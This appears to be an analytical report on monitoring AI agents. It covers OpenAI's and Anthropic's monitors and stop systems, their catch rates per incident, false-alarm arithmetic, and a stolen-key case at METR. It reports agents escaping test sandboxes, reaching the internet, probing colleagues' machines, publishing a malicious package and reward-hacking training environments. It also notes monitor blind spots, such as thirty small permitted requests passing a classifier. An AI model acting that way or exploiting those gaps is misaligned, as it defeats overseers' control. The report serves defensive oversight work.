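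The structuring offence requires proof of purpose, which is hard to get for people and harder for agents. An agent that divides a report into ten jobs may be trying to stay below a limit, or it may have chosen the fastest way to do the calculation. A ledger avoids this difficulty because it counts the GPUs regardless of why the agent requested them. A person could review patterns that look odd but break no limit, as banks do with suspicious transactions. That review would need to be selective. A Treasury official quoted in Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* called the time and money spent reporting structuring data on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

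The threat of prison also deters people from structuring, but nothing comparable applies to an agent. An organisation can only restrict the agent, retrain it, or hold the people who run it responsible.

Another large difference is that a bank must verify who is behind a reportable transaction and record details such as a driving licence number. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from US bank regulators, says that writing "known customer" on the report is not allowed. An agent can open accounts under invented names, and a ledger that relied on those names would count it as several agents. Several agents can also share one credential and be counted as one. Inside a company, the software that starts each agent could give it an identity tied to a responsible person, but no one can do that across the public internet. Even for banks, the question of how to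 identify the people behind a business customer is still unsettled. FinCEN proposed a revised rule on it in November, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026).

Bank reporting can also tolerate some missed transactions. FinCEN accepts, in a proposal quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit one. Missing a $9,000 deposit changes the total by only $9,000, but leaving an administrator's password out of a ledger of what an agent holds can make the other entries almost irrelevant.

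Bank reports arrive too slowly to be a model for controlling agents. A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it detects the relevant facts. In July, OpenAI's agents took three days to go from their first messages on the rebuilt package store to running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

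## Monitoring whole runs and total use

Since the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to react to agents within minutes or seconds. Before then, neither watched all of its agents closely. In March, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls keeping close tabs on agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of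 transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### What the new measures examine

The measures differ in how much of an agent's activity they take in at once.

| Measure | What it examines | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents (July) | One run, up to the current step | The run pauses and its user decides whether to continue |
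| OpenAI's layered monitor (August) | One run, first in fragments and then as a whole | Staff receive an alert and may pause the work |
| Anthropic's blocking classifier (August) | One proposed action | The action does not run, the task ends and a person receives an alert |
| Anthropic's transcript reviews (July to September) | Many finished runs | Staff investigate |

OpenAI built the July monitor after a model designed to work alone for very long periods had repeatedly got around restrictions during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that monitoring must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but the company gives no rate. It judged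 all the missed actions to be of low severity. In one missed case, when a resource disappeared, the model began logging in to other machines in its user's part of the system and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees.

The August monitor covers all training and evaluation in which sufficiently capable models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they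 should pause the work. The August statement gives no detection or false-alarm rate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response, and reports tests of the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping an agent after a separate monitor detects a problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system is connected to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitor sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request. The delay occurs because the software stores recent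 approvals for a short time. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, places these controls among safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

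Stopping a job leaves its credentials, accounts and running programs in place, so a responder also needs a list of them to revoke or shut down each one.

Anthropic's classifier acts before a flagged tool call runs. It checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic has also added a similar classifier to its training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. Because the classifier targets boundary violations, it would probably not flag an agent that obtained thirty tokens through thirty permitted requests.

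Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. It asks them to give the same description to a monitor that watches the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond those targets and actions.

### How much the monitors catch

In its September investigation, Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of three incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. It reports that the new blocking classifier catches such behaviour "reliably", but gives no percentage. It gives more detail for two older monitors, Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor that reads transcripts later.

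| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Incident flagged, no percentage given |

These percentages measure the share of actions flagged, not the share of incidents detected. A single flag can expose a run, and some of the unflagged actions may have been harmless. Still, Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried it most. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the monitor's input, leaving only messages, tool calls and results, the share of actions flagged rose to about 50%. This favours giving at least one monitor a record of what the agent did without its written reasoning. Counts of accounts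 or GPUs already leave that reasoning out.

The internal research model's low block rate of 7% matters less because auto mode also calls in a person after twenty refusals in total. An agent that kept going would reach twenty refusals after about 286 actions on average. That is far too late to prevent a one-off destructive act, but calling in a person then could still interrupt a slow accumulation of access.

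There was plenty of time for such an interruption in the Mythos 5 run. The model reached the real internet by its 30th action but didn't publish its malicious package until around its 1,400th. In between, it spent hundreds of actions trying to get an email address, a phone number and money. A single failed registration is unremarkable, but hundreds of such actions are strange in a test that was supposed to have no internet access.

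In July, Anthropic retrospectively searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident because the AI agent it used to find the relevant records overlooked some runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations, training runs, hacking tests by its own staff and logs of helper agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

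The first scan looked for internet access, not wrongdoing, so most of the 9.2 million can't be counted as false alarms. The search found four known incidents again, but this doesn't establish how many unknown ones it would catch. Anthropic describes a search for severe cases in individual transcripts, but no step that adds up what agents gained across them.

### A thousand false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real cases are very rare. Suppose a developer monitors a million runs, of which ten contain a serious unauthorised acquisition. If the monitor catches 90% of the real cases and flags 0.1% of the harmless runs, it will flag nine real cases and about 1,000 harmless runs.

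If *p* is the share of runs with a real case, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999) ≈ 0.9%.

At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than four working weeks to check them all. Catching the tenth real case would hardly change the result, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and make one alarm in 12 real.

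A second, more careful review can achieve a similar reduction, which is a reason to build monitoring in layers. If the second review dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about 18 alarms, eight of them real. Together, the two stages miss about two of the ten cases. They could miss more if they rely on similar models, because a case that misleads the first may also mislead the second.

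A published rate per action can differ greatly from the rate per run. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test. If such errors were independent, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. That may be tolerable when the agent can try another approach, but it would be very disruptive if every block ended the task.

People who see many false alarms may begin to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives. As a result, the environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's 30-minute rule guards against the same mistake by making a pause the expected response when staff are unsure.

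### Three weeks on a stolen key

In March 2026, human attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available AI models. METR (2026) reports that the attackers used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. A researcher had left the key on a personal cloud computer that ran agents. A fault in the researcher's software had silently switched off the login check, which exposed the machine to the public internet for several days.

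The key was valid and METR was entitled to use the models, so checking individual requests would have revealed little wrong. The only problem was the total usage, and METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed it. Its staff were used to experiments that consume huge amounts of model output and produce frequent errors, including spurious warnings about exceeding usage limits. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests rejected for exceeding those limits. Finally, the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time nobody could set a limit on keys of that kind.

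The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day. A small company in Mexico had a theft at a comparable rate in February, when someone used its stolen key to run up about $82,000 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company normally spent $180 a month, so almost any alert based on past use would have caught the change. At METR, a similar sum could be mistaken for the cost of another large evaluation.

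METR discovered the theft when staff recognised that the increase in use was not part of an evaluation. An organisation could compare its total use with its planned evaluations every day. If the planned evaluations account for $100,000 of use and the day's total is $130,000, someone has to explain the remaining $30,000. An alert that went off only when use doubled would miss it. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, worked to remove uninformative alerts, and begun monitoring for unusual use of keys.

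An agent that found the key and used it to run helpers could produce the same pattern. Its requests would also be valid, and its usage would also look like research unless someone compared it with the work METR had planned.

### Joining the records and owning the total

The comparison needs records that different organisations hold. METR knew which evaluations it had planned, while the company that supplied the models could count every request made with the key. Inside a single developer, the job scheduler records GPU use, another service issues tokens, and the package store logs what agents upload. To combine these records, the services have to use the same labels for runs, agents and owners. OpenAI's Control Room already connects every research job, which makes it a natural place to add up the computing power used.

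Somebody must also be responsible for total use. The user of a paused run can explain its purpose but can't see a thousand others, while the owner of a package store sees the combined traffic without knowing which tests should have produced it. One workable arrangement is to let a central team read the totals and stop jobs, and to require whoever assigned the work to justify unusual use. METR's credits were free, so no budget holder would have received a surprising bill. An organisation should therefore name an owner even for resources that cost it nothing.

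The strongest objection to joining records is privacy. Transcripts can contain personal data, confidential work and colleagues' messages, and a central archive attracts intruders. In May, for example, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including sensitive transcripts that staff had put in the database by accident. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that anyone had used it to reach non-public data.

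Tracking totals requires much less information than reviewing transcripts. A ledger can record that a run holds three access tokens and eight GPUs without storing its prompts or reasoning, and staff can open the transcript only when a total needs explaining. This reduces the exposure of sensitive information but doesn't eliminate it, because a list of who used which systems, and when, can still reveal a confidential project. The ledger therefore needs its own access limits and deletion date.

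The other main objection is that monitoring takes too much computing. OpenAI estimates that its layered monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement, because the estimate covers only the monitored work. Filtering reduces the computing needed. After Anthropic's first scan, for example, Claude had to read only 2% of the transcripts. Adding up GPUs or spending takes far less computing than having a model read every step, because schedulers and billing systems already produce the numbers.

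The harm from interrupting work is harder to measure. OpenAI made the first version of its July monitor deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary pauses. Anthropic doesn't use its public products' hacking classifiers in its hacking tests because the classifiers would flag the test instructions themselves. A limit on outside accounts and credentials would interfere with such tests much less, since an agent can usually show its skill against a practice target without acquiring either.
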